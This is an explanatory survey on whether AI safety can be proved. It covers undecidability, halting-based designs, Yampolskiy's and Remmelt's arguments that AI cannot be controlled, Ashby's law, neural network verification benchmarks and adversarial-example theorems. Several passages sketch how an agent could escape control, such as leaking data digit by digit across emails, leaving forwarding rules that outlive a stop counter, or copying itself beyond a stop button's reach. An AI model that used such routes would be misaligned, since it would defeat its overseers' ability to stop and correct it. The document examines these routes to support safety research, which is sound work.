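Rice's theorem concerns programs that may use unlimited memory and time. A trained network that computes a single output performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. If its input has $L$ bits, someone could in principle run all $2^L$ possible inputs and check each output. As Melo and colleagues point out, whether such a network is safe is therefore decidable. With 20 bits there are only about a million inputs to check, but a language model has far too many, so any practical proof about a large network needs a method that doesn't require checking every input.

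Loops can take away this guarantee. A language model generates tokens until it produces one that marks the end, and nothing ensures that it ever will. Developers usually solve this by setting a maximum length. But an agent runs the model inside a further loop, which may have no such limit. If the agent can also write and run programs with no limit on memory or time, then determining whether it will ever do harm includes determining what arbitrary programs will do, so Rice's theorem applies. Such an agent might run the Goldbach script, which a model without tools can only read as text.

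Every real computer has finite memory. A computer with $M$ bits of memory has at most $2^M$ states, so without outside input it must either stop or repeat a state and then loop forever. However, a single megabit allows about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ states, far too many to examine. An agent on the internet also receives input from other people's machines and can store data on them. Treating such an agent as having unlimited memory is therefore a reasonable idealisation.

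*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the halting problem to argue that any AI powerful enough for general intelligence will be unpredictable. If a system can run any program, some inputs will lead to behaviour that no general method can foresee. But the system may still be predictable on the inputs it receives in practice. For example, a universal computer running a calculator program is very predictable.

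Gumbau Mezquita argues that restricting AI to finite systems doesn't make a general safety guarantee possible. He accepts that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though checking it may take impossibly long. But he points out that no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds across all finite systems, and he thinks a guarantee must cover all of them because an AI that rewrites itself might become any of them.

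Gumbau Mezquita then applies Rice's theorem to the rewriting. Let $\Phi$ be a procedure that turns each program into its successor. If $\Phi$ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and some further technical conditions hold, no algorithm can decide for every program whether $\Phi$ preserves its status as safe or unsafe. This rules out a universal test that developers could apply to any self-modification before allowing it. But a particular system can sometimes be proved safe even if its behaviour keeps changing, contrary to his conclusion that a lasting certificate of safety is possible only once behaviour has stopped changing. For example, if a program outputs 1 today, rewrites itself to output 2 tomorrow, and continues in this way forever, it is easy to prove that it will only ever output numbers.

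### Systems that always stop

Melo and colleagues accept that no general procedure can check every AI system for safety. They conclude that designers should instead start from parts already proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proven property. For example, a single network layer always finishes after a fixed number of steps, so any finite stack of layers does too. With a few parts and rules of this kind, a designer can build infinitely many systems and have a proof for each.

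They also require the whole system to halt. Their method uses a judge, a function $J(i, o)$ that determines whether output $o$ is acceptable for input $i$, and a judge can't assess an output that never arrives. If the system always halts, the designer can add a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces any rejected output with a default that the judge accepts, such as "I can't help with that". Every output then satisfies the judge, however the designer trained the network.

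For agents, Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps, from which no input can bring it back. There should be few enough final states, perhaps about 32, for human experts to examine each one. They also suggest giving the system a goal that makes it increasingly costly to keep running:

$$U(t, s) = R(s) - \alpha e^{\beta t}.$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$, $t$ is the time, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast the penalty grows. If the reward can never exceed 100, and $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1 per minute, the penalty exceeds any possible reward after about 46 minutes. The counter is the safer of the two mechanisms. The formula makes a system stop only if the system is optimising $U$, and Melo and colleagues themselves start from the worry that a trained network may have learned a different objective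 from the one its designers specified. A counter outside the network works whatever objective the network has learned.

The proposal leaves most of the safety problem unsolved, as its proponents acknowledge. If a system always halts, it is possible in principle to decide whether it is safe, but it can still be unsafe. The filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the judge, which the proposal assumes someone has already written, so it is still difficult to specify what counts as a bank statement. If the judge is itself a trained network, it can make mistakes, and the filter then guarantees only that the outputs passed an unreliable test.

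Judging each output separately does not help much either if an agent can send an account number one digit at a time in separate emails. The counter would stop the agent, but a forwarding rule that the agent had set up on the mail server would keep running. Melo and colleagues report no experiments and leave the application to language models for later. Their argument does show that undecidability does not prevent people from building some provably safe systems. Researchers working on safety by construction are trying to find out whether any of these would be as useful as today's agents.

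### Yampolskiy's case

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Roman Yampolskiy (2022) defends a broader claim that relies only partly on computability. He asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He focuses on what he considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can verify and fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

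He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car does when a passenger says "Please stop the car!":

- Explicit control: the car brakes at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Implicit control: it stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder.
- Aligned control: it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Delegated control: it doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good.

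Yampolskiy claims that none of these can provide both complete safety and complete control. He argues against explicit control with the order "Disobey!", which an AI can't obey without also disobeying it. This proves that no system can carry out every order that someone can put into words, because some orders contradict themselves. The same is true of a human servant. A car that responds to "Disobey!" with an error message can still brake whenever the passenger asks. An AI doesn't need to follow contradictory orders for people to constrain it or switch it off.

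Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control is philosophical. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, once proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that these improved people would have different values from people alive today, so the AI would be serving somebody else. The objection is serious, but its strength depends on how far the values would diverge, which he can't prove.

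He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that give up some safety for control or the reverse. He illustrates this with curves in which control falls and autonomy rises as AI becomes more capable, but he doesn't derive them from data or a theorem. He also grants that a system at a suitable point between the extremes could be very beneficial and pose only limited risk, which is a much weaker position than saying that nobody can control advanced AI. He answers that anything less than 100% safety is insufficient when human survival is at stake. Almost no existing software would meet that standard either. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are still confident, for practical purposes, that these programs won't start a nuclear war, but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

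The rest of his case consists of impossibility results from control theory, philosophy and other fields, mostly presented as long quotations. He admits that this forces him to cherry-pick. He reasons that if controlling AI requires solving some smaller problem, and that problem is unsolvable, then nobody can control AI. This is valid, but someone has to show for each result that controlling AI requires solving that problem. For example, he cites the fact that some systems have states that no control signal can bring about. Kalman's test identifies linear systems of this kind, but many other linear systems pass the test, so we can't infer from this fact whether any particular AI has such states. His complaint that nobody had published a proof that the control problem is solvable either is better supported.

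### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The most general result in his collection is the law of requisite variety, from the 1950s, by Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. The law holds that a regulator needs as many responses as there are disturbances to counter. More exactly, suppose there are $D$ possible disturbances and the regulator has $R$ responses. Suppose also that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then even the best regulator leaves at least $D/R$ possible outcomes. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, at least one response must be used for four or more disturbances, which produce at least four outcomes. To hold the outcome to a single value, the regulator would need 12 responses.

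Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligence would need an enormous variety of responses to act safely in the real world, and that limiting what it does would take this variety away. He also cites a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby that the simplest of the most successful regulators of a system must be a model of that system. He concludes that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model it.

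But a regulator rarely needs to hold the outcome to a single value. In the example, if all four outcomes are acceptable, three responses are enough. A thermostat can handle many combinations of weather, open windows and guests with only two responses, on and off, because these disturbances all act through the temperature and a degree more or less doesn't matter. The theorem about models likewise concerns the best possible regulators, and an adequate one can be much cruder. A bank that limits cash withdrawals to £500 a day doesn't need a model of a thief, however clever, as long as the thief can't change the limit.

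An AI's capability affects whether this last condition holds. A stop button is a single response that works against any kind of misbehaviour if stopping is always acceptable and the button always works. If an agent can copy itself to other machines, the button no longer covers every case, and the agent's operators need additional responses.

Ashby also pointed out a limit on control by correction. A thermostat reacts only after the temperature has drifted, so it can never hold the temperature constant. If it did, it would have no information about what to correct. The drift is harmless in a living room, but for an AI system whose first serious error might be irreversible, this limit would be a reason to want control by design. Ashby did not find his law discouraging. He compared it to conservation of energy, which ruled out perpetual motion but was of great value to engineers.

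### The "limits to control" argument

Remmelt Ellen, who coordinates the research programme AI Safety Camp, looks at control over much longer periods. In *The Control Problem* (Remmelt, 2023), he claims that no method can safely contain the global effects of self-sustaining learning machinery. The underlying argument comes from Forrest Landry, who calls it substrate-needs convergence.

The argument concerns what Remmelt calls fully autonomous AI in *Limits to Control*, meaning artificial components that keep learning and maintain themselves without humans or any other organic life. This AI would constantly change and affect its surroundings in new ways. A control system would have to detect and model these effects and correct the harmful ones, but it could track only some of them. Machines do well in conditions that would kill people, so the changes that help the AI last would gradually make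 the Earth less habitable. The AI's physical needs would eventually override any goals its designers had given it.

Remmelt's argument is weakest on how much has to be controlled. He defines control as the ability of one system to influence another so as to reach a "desired subset of state space". If that subset contains every state of the world in which people can survive, it is very large, and a controller can ignore most effects as long as the few that matter, such as temperature and the composition of the air, stay within bounds. To prove control impossible, he would have to show that some lethal effect will always escape correction. One reader, in a comment on *The Control Problem*, accepted that machines might turn the Earth into one big foundry, but asked why this was logically necessary, as promised, when the machines would have the rest of the solar system to work with.

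The time span also matters. Remmelt takes "long term" to mean forever in theory and hundreds of years in practice. If control has a 0.1% chance of failing irreversibly each year, the risk is about 39% over 500 years and over 99.99% over 10,000 years. Over an infinite time, any constant risk, however small, makes failure certain. But if the risk starts at 0.1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 0.2%. So failure is certain over an infinite time only if the risk does not fall fast enough, which the argument would have to prove. A commenter on *Designing for perpetual control*, a related essay, observed that human society also keeps learning and might destroy itself, so the same logic would apply to people without AI.

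Remmelt lists impossibility theorems among the things research on limits to control is "aiming to discover and verify", so the argument is better read as a hypothesis about the long-term evolution of machines. It also applies only to machinery that does not need people. Current AI systems depend on people for their chips, electricity and repairs, and nothing in the argument shows that their operators could not constrain them or switch them off.

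## Can the behaviour of one particular network be proved?

Undecidability rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but people can still prove properties of a particular network. A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof. It takes the trained network, a set of inputs, and a specification that the output must meet for every input in the set. It either proves that the network meets the specification, finds a counterexample (an input in the set whose output breaks the specification), or runs out of time.

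### A network small enough to check by hand

Take the network

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Each ReLU is one unit of the network. The input $x$ can be anything from 0 to 2, and the specification is that $f$ is at most 1.5. Trying a few inputs suggests that this is true, since $f(0.5) = 0.5$ and $f(1.7) = 1.7 - 0.7 = 1$, but there are infinitely many inputs to try.

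The method that needs the least computation bounds each unit separately. The first unit lies between 0 and 2. Since $x - 1$ lies between $-1$ and 1, the second unit lies between 0 and 1. Their difference is at least $0 - 1 = -1$ and at most $2 - 0 = 2$. This range is correct but too wide to prove the specification. For $f$ to reach 2, the first unit would have to be 2 while the second was 0, and no single $x$ gives both values.

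Splitting the inputs at $x = 1$ solves the problem. The second unit is off up to $x = 1$, so $f(x) = x$, which lies between 0 and 1. Both units are on from $x = 1$ onward, so $f(x) = x - (x - 1) = 1$. The true range is therefore 0 to 1, which proves the specification. The split helps because we know which units are on in each part, so $f$ becomes a linear formula in which $x$ can cancel.

There is also a way to prove it without splitting. The first unit is never off, so $f(x) = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$. For any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is never below the line $\alpha z$. Hence

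$$f(x) \le x - \alpha(x-1),$$

and the right-hand side is at most $2 - \alpha$ for the allowed inputs. A slope of 0 gives the useless bound of 2 again, but any slope of at least 0.5 proves the specification, and a slope of 1 gives the exact maximum.

In larger networks, there may be no choice of slopes that works well enough for the whole input set, and the verifier then has to split the problem into cases. A unit is undecided if it is on for some inputs in the set and off for others. With $n$ undecided units there are up to $2^n$ combinations of on and off units, each with its own linear formula. A network with 300 undecided units could have about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations. In practice many are impossible, and good bounds can eliminate large groups at once, but no known method avoids this exponential growth for every network.

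### Why no method is fast for every network

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input in a given set leads to an output in a given bad set, where linear inequalities describe both sets. Schilling and Zimmermann note in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that Sälzer and Lange later fixed some issues in the proof, mainly in how it represents real numbers.

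A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer can be checked quickly, and here the check only requires running the network on the bad input. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. A method that was fast for all networks would therefore also solve thousands of scheduling, packing and logic problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

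A logic formula, for example, can be translated into a network. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 for false or 1 for true, and the formula requires "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ outputs 1 if that requirement fails and 0 if it holds. A network that sums one such unit for each requirement can output 0 only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. Further units can rule out inputs other than 0 and 1.

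VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, includes 100 networks that encode formulas in a similar way. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that four tools settled all 100 within time limits averaging about 100 seconds per network. The largest formulas had 100 variables, which gives about $10^{30}$ possible assignments. NP-completeness concerns how computing time grows in the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify, even if it encodes a kind of problem known to be hard.

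It does put the defender at a disadvantage, though. One bad input proves a network unsafe, but nobody knows how to give a similarly short proof for every safe network.

### What present verifiers can prove

The best current verifiers use branch and bound. They compute linear bounds layer by layer, as with the line $\alpha z$ above. If the bounds don't settle the question, the verifier picks a unit that could be on or off and splits the problem into those two cases. It computes tighter bounds for each case, drops the cases where the bounds prove the specification, and splits the others again. Most tools also search directly for counterexamples. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses gradients to find slopes that tighten the bounds and processes many cases at once on a graphics chip.

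Branching makes a large difference. SuperSimple, a deliberately plain entry that computes bounds but never branches, proved 544 properties in the competition's main track. α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 and found counterexamples to another 1,182, which left 209 of the 3,373 tasks unsettled. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
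|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, VGG16 network | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The original checks on the aircraft networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 tasks within a limit of 116 seconds per task.

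The difficulty of a proof depends as much on the set of inputs it must cover as on the number of weights. All the tasks for VGG16, the largest network, were solved, but each concerns one photograph and small changes to it, in some cases to a single pixel, so the proof does not cover other photographs. The aircraft specifications cover whole ranges of flight situations, which is feasible partly because the network has only five inputs.

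Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this involves a trade-off with accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained this way that classified 83.5% of small test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, a verifier could prove that the answer would stay correct if every colour value shifted by up to 2 steps out of 255. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly, but the verifier could prove this for only 60.3%, and it ran out of time on 14% of the photographs, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

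### Can we trust the verifiers?

Verifiers are software and have bugs. The organisers penalised 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The penalties covered both false claims of proof and invalid counterexamples. Vibecheck, which researchers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with no penalties.

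False claims of proof are harder to catch, because the organisers reject one only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while no other tool proved more than 123. This may be a real advance, but the designers of the benchmark warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, because they removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

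Rounding causes a subtler problem. On 50 tasks about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN claimed 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck found 17 counterexamples. At least one property was therefore reported as both proved and violated, yet neither tool lost points. The likely reason is that the rules also accept counterexamples that violate the output condition only if a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed. Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so a property proved for exact numbers may narrowly fail when the network runs on a computer. The organisers eventually want to require every claim of safety to come with a proof that others can check.

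### The distance to a language model

The developers of the leading proprietary models don't publish their sizes, but Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion weights, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16. Language models are transformers, which are networks built around attention. The two vision transformers in the table are each more than ten million times smaller than Kimi K2. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and also replaced one standard component. The two networks classify only about 60% of their test images correctly.

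Proofs may require less computation if researchers first work out how a network does its task. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tests this on tiny transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. Running such a model on every possible list proves how accurate it is, but this quickly takes too much computation as lists get longer. A shorter proof can use the fact that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. The prover then only has to bound how far the model departs from this account.

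The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs tended to give looser bounds, but a more faithful account of the mechanism made the bounds tighter. The main obstacle was that parts of the weights remained unexplained. The proofs had to assume the worst case for each of these parts, and the errors accumulated. The proofs also gave a minimum for the model's average accuracy, which is weaker than a worst-case guarantee.

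In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied set-based methods to real but old language models, including GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They tried to prove that an attention head, a component that selects which tokens to draw on, keeps attending most to the same token when the input changes slightly. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2 as detectors of repeated names. On 60 prompts with small changes, Zhang and colleagues could certify one of these heads every time, but the other in only 1.7% of cases. When the changes were four times as large, they could certify neither.

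The changes are far smaller than any edit to a text. Zhang and colleagues alter the embeddings, the numbers into which a model first converts its tokens, by 0.001 to 0.002. This is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the proved sets contain no second message that somebody could type. For deeper layers and whole outputs, the calculation also relies on an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. A search for counterexamples found none, but this is weaker than a full worst-case proof. Even so, these methods can reveal fragile components that look sound on a single input.

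### Writing down what is unsafe

Even with unlimited computing power, someone would still have to write the specification. For the aircraft networks, this is manageable. They advise pilots which way to turn, and one requirement is that they must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers can express this as inequalities about positions, speeds and the network's five outputs. A network can still violate a clear specification, as the 47 counterexamples show, but everyone can agree on what counts as a failure.

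A controller also runs repeatedly, and each decision changes its next input. Sasaki and co-authors explain that VNN-COMP checks a network by itself, while their companion competition, ARCH-COMP, checks the whole controlled system. Schilling and Zimmermann call such a system safe if it never reaches a stated set of bad states from a stated set of initial states. They proved that safety is undecidable when there is no time limit, even for a network with three inputs and three outputs that receives its own output back as input. One of the three numbers can hold the current line of a program and the other two can serve as counters, so each pass through the network carries out one instruction. Predicting whether the system reaches a certain state can then be as hard as the halting problem.

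Designers can often avoid this difficulty by finding a set of states that the system never leaves. For example, the small network $f$ maps every input between 0 and 2 to an output between 0 and 1, which is again an allowed input. Feeding the output back in therefore always gives another output between 0 and 1, so a proof about one pass covers any number of passes. One VNN-COMP benchmark applies this idea to control tasks with two to six state variables. The best tools proved the required property for six of its twelve networks and found counterexamples for the other six.

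Even then, the proof covers only a model of the physical world. A benchmark about a small drone, for example, replaces the physics with a second neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion. Engineers can test the approximation by flying the drone, because the model's state and the drone's state are measured in the same physical quantities.

Language has no such agreed set of quantities. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the safety methods of control engineering are hard to transfer to learned systems because they rely on explicit mathematical descriptions of a system. The paper's definition of AI safety includes "preventing harm, and averting undesirable behavior". People can discuss this definition and apply it to cases, but a verifier needs a formula, and nobody has one for "harm" or "deception".

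The safeNLP benchmark replaces such a concept with something researchers can compute. Part of it concerns chatbots that should admit to being machines when a user asks. The researchers generated variations of such questions, used a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier then had to prove that a small classifier assigns every point in the box to the right class.

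A proof about the box falls far short of proving that a chatbot never deceives anyone about being a machine. A new wording of the question might fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers. Recognising the question also doesn't guarantee an honest answer. A counterexample, in turn, may be a point in the box that corresponds to no sentence, so it is unclear how many of the 662 counterexamples would matter to a real user. The benchmark is still useful for testing verifiers, and the researchers suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger systems.

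Some requirements for an agent are easy to state exactly. For example, the mail assistant's owner might want it to write only to addresses in the contact list. But an ordinary program outside the network can check each address before an email goes out, which is much easier than proving anything about a trillion weights. A proof about the network would be most valuable for requirements that no simple check can enforce, such as never misleading the owner, but nobody can yet state these exactly. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme that aims for such proofs, therefore need usable specifications as well as faster verifiers.

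## Must a capable network have inputs on which it fails?

Researchers can rarely prove that a large network has no inputs on which it fails, and people who look for such inputs usually find them. These inputs may exist because of flaws in current training methods, or they may be unavoidable in any useful network. Several theorems bear on the question, but each depends on conditions that a real network may not meet.

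### Photographs that fool classifiers

An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen to make a network fail. Szegedy and colleagues, and separately Biggio and colleagues, demonstrated such inputs for image classifiers in 2013. A change to a photograph's pixels, often too small for a person to notice, could change the label the network gave it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) recount in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* how researchers then proposed a series of defences that others quickly broke. In 2018 one team broke a group of defences from the same conference.

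A more durable defence is adversarial training. For each training image, the developers search for a small change that makes the network fail, then train it to label the changed image correctly. Progress with this method has been slow. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary classifiers get nearly every unaltered photograph right. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a classifier that was still right 74% of the time when an automated attack could shift every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. This beat the previous record by three percentage points. They predicted that larger models and more data would raise accuracy under this attack to about 90% at most. They estimated that people would have a similar limit, because some of the altered images no longer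 show the original object.

Proved robustness is further behind, since the 66.0% that Ladner and colleagues reported covers shifts only a quarter as large.

### Why most points lie close to an error

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, suggested that adversarial inputs come from a low but non-zero error rate combined with the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. An image with 10,000 pixels is a point in 10,000 dimensions, one for each pixel.

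The unit sphere in $n$ dimensions consists of all points at distance 1 from the centre. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of this sphere, and that its errors form a cap, the part of the sphere above a certain height in one direction. The squares of a point's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so a single coordinate is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. For large $n$, the height of a random point approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. A normal variable is more than 3.09 standard deviations above its mean 0.1% of the time, so the cap starts at a height of $3.09/\sqrt{n}$. A typical point has a height near 0, which puts it about

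$$\frac{3.09}{\sqrt{n}}$$

away from an error. This is 0.31 for $n = 100$ and 0.031 for $n = 10{,}000$. Two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart whatever the dimension, so in 10,000 dimensions a typical point has to move only about 2% of that distance to reach an error.

A cap is also the best case for the classifier, because among error regions of a given size, it has the fewest points nearby. This follows from the isoperimetric inequality, which *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) cites. If the errors were scattered over the sphere, most points would be closer to an error.

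The distance grows slowly as accuracy improves. If the error rate falls 10,000-fold, from one in a thousand to one in ten million, 3.09 becomes 5.20 and the distance increases by about two-thirds.

Gilmer and colleagues tested this on an artificial task. Each input came from one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the network had to identify which. Some networks made fewer than one error in ten million on random points, yet most points still had a misclassified point close by. These networks were nearly as robust as geometry allows for their error rate.

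However, a simple rule classifies every input correctly by checking whether its distance from the centre is below 1.15. With this rule, no input is close to an error, because there are none. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a robust classifier for the same kind of data by another method, although it reports that training standard networks to be robust on this data becomes extremely difficult in high dimensions. The geometric argument therefore proves that a network with some errors is fragile on such data, but not that a network must have errors.

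### How real images may escape

Shafahi and colleagues proved a more general result. Let $V$ be the density of a class of inputs at its densest point, relative to an even spread over the sphere. If the classifier assigns this class to at most half the sphere, then a random member of the class is either misclassified or within $\epsilon$ of a point with a different label, with probability at least

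$$1 - V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}.$$

For a class spread evenly over half the sphere, $V$ is 2. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, fewer than five points in a million are safe.

Their definition counts any nearby change of label, even a correct one. If two classes each fill half the sphere, most points lie close to the true border, where even a perfect classifier changes its label. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes this definition from a stricter one, which requires the classifier to be wrong at the nearby point. Similar theorems hold under the stricter definition, but they assume an error region already exists, as in the cap example.

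The theorem also assumes that the class is not too concentrated. For images, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, Shafahi and colleagues derived a similar bound,

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon},$$

where $U$ is the highest density of the class and $\epsilon$ is the ordinary length of the change. If the images were random noise, $U$ would be small and a change of length 1 would be enough for nearly all of them. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, that is less than one step out of 255 per colour value.

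Real photographs are much more concentrated than noise, which quickly makes the bound useless. Suppose the images in a CIFAR-10 class were random except that each of their 3,072 colour values fell in the darker half of its range. The density $U$ would be $2^{3072}$, and the bound would stay below zero until $\epsilon$ reached about 18. Two random images from this class are only about 11 apart, so the theorem would guarantee only what an attacker could already achieve by replacing the image with another one. The bound is also weak when robustness is measured by the largest change to any single colour value, which is the most common measure.

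Shafahi and colleagues tested whether having more dimensions in itself makes networks easier to fool. They enlarged MNIST's 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that this doesn't change the best possible robustness, since doubling the width and height doubles both the image's length as a vector and the change needed to fool every classifier. Adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicted, but normally trained networks became easier to fool as the images grew, so the training caused their added vulnerability.

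CIFAR-10 images have about as many dimensions as digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, even after adversarial training. The researchers attribute this largely to the greater variety of photographs, which makes each class less concentrated. They conclude that every task has limits on robustness, but that nobody can calculate them for real images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the geometric result as a warning rather than proof that robust image recognition is impossible.

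A classifier that can answer "I don't know" has another way to avoid misclassifying inputs, which is to leave most of the input space unlabelled. An attacker could still alter a photograph so that the classifier gives no answer. This would matter for a self-driving car, which can't always stop safely when its classifier can't interpret the camera image.

### Smooth fitting takes a large network

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves a theorem that gives a reason to expect networks to become less fragile, in one respect, as they grow. If they instead became more fragile, more capable networks should be harder to control.

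A function's Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. If $L$ is small, a small change to the input can't alter the output much. Suppose a network with $p$ weights fits $n$ training examples, each a list of $d$ numbers, and the labels contain random noise. If it fits them more closely than the noise should allow, then, apart from logarithmic factors,

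$$L \gtrsim \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the fit goes below the noise level. A network needs only about $n$ weights to fit the data, but about $nd$ to fit it smoothly.

The proof starts from the fact that, on data of the kind the theorem covers, a smooth function has nearly the same value at most points. The chance that a given such function fits the noise in $n$ labels is therefore tiny, roughly $e^{-nd\varepsilon^2/L^2}$. A network with $p$ weights can represent very roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit the noise, $p$ must be at least about $nd\varepsilon^2/L^2$, which rearranges to the formula above.

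CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so $nd$ is about 154 million. If we ignore the constants, a network with 1.5 million weights would have to be at least ten times as steep as one with 154 million. These numbers are only illustrative. Real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have colour values, so the relevant $d$ is probably much smaller.

The law gives only a necessary condition. A large network can be smooth, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will make it smooth, and a smooth network can still be wrong. The law concerns networks that fit noise, and it assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions vary little across them. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves versions for some less regular data, for networks with several outputs, and for examples that depend on each other.

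The guarantee is weaker without the isoperimetry condition. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on steepness of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, which does not include $d$, for any data in a bounded space. They also proved that for some data no function of any size can fit the examples smoothly if $n$ grows faster than exponentially with $d$, because the steepness must then be of order $n^{1/d}$. With 3,072 dimensions, $n^{1/d}$ reaches 2 only with $2^{3072}$ examples, so this limit is no obstacle for photographs.

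### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can find

Even if a robust network exists, training may not find it. In *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) proved that for some problems such a network exists but no algorithm can find it. They studied reconstructing images from incomplete measurements, as when a magnetic resonance scanner takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels. Errors in these images can harm patients. In a 2020 competition for such systems, one network added a blood vessel that did not exist.

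Many different images agree with incomplete measurements, so a standard method picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With two unknowns and the single measurement $x_1 + a x_2 = 1$, the method minimizes $|x_1| + |x_2|$. If $a$ is slightly below 1, the answer is $(1, 0)$. If $a$ is slightly above 1, the answer is very close to $(0, 1)$. A network that outputs the correct answer exists in both cases. But an algorithm that has to produce that network from a decimal approximation of $a$ can read any number of digits and must eventually stop. If all the digits it has read are consistent with $a = 1$, the true value may still lie on either side of 1, and no output is close to both answers.

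The theorem makes this barrier depend on the accuracy required. Colbrook, in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, a talk on the result, gives the exact statement. For any whole number $K$ of at least 3, there is a class of well-behaved problems with these properties:

- No algorithm can produce networks accurate to $K$ digits for the whole class, and a randomised algorithm cannot do so with a probability above one half.
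- An algorithm can reach $K-1$ digits, but there is no limit to the amount of training data it may need.
- An algorithm can reach $K-2$ digits with a fixed amount of data, which may be as small as one likes.

Neither more computing power nor a different network design helps. In an experiment with a target error of 0.001, two kinds of network ended with errors of about 0.0030 and 0.0026, and more precise data didn't improve the results.

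The result's conditions limit what it implies for control. The algorithm must solve every problem in a class that the mathematicians chose because it includes such jumps, and it never receives the exact numbers. The barrier may also lie beyond the precision anyone needs. If $K$ is 6, for example, a fixed amount of data is enough for four correct digits.

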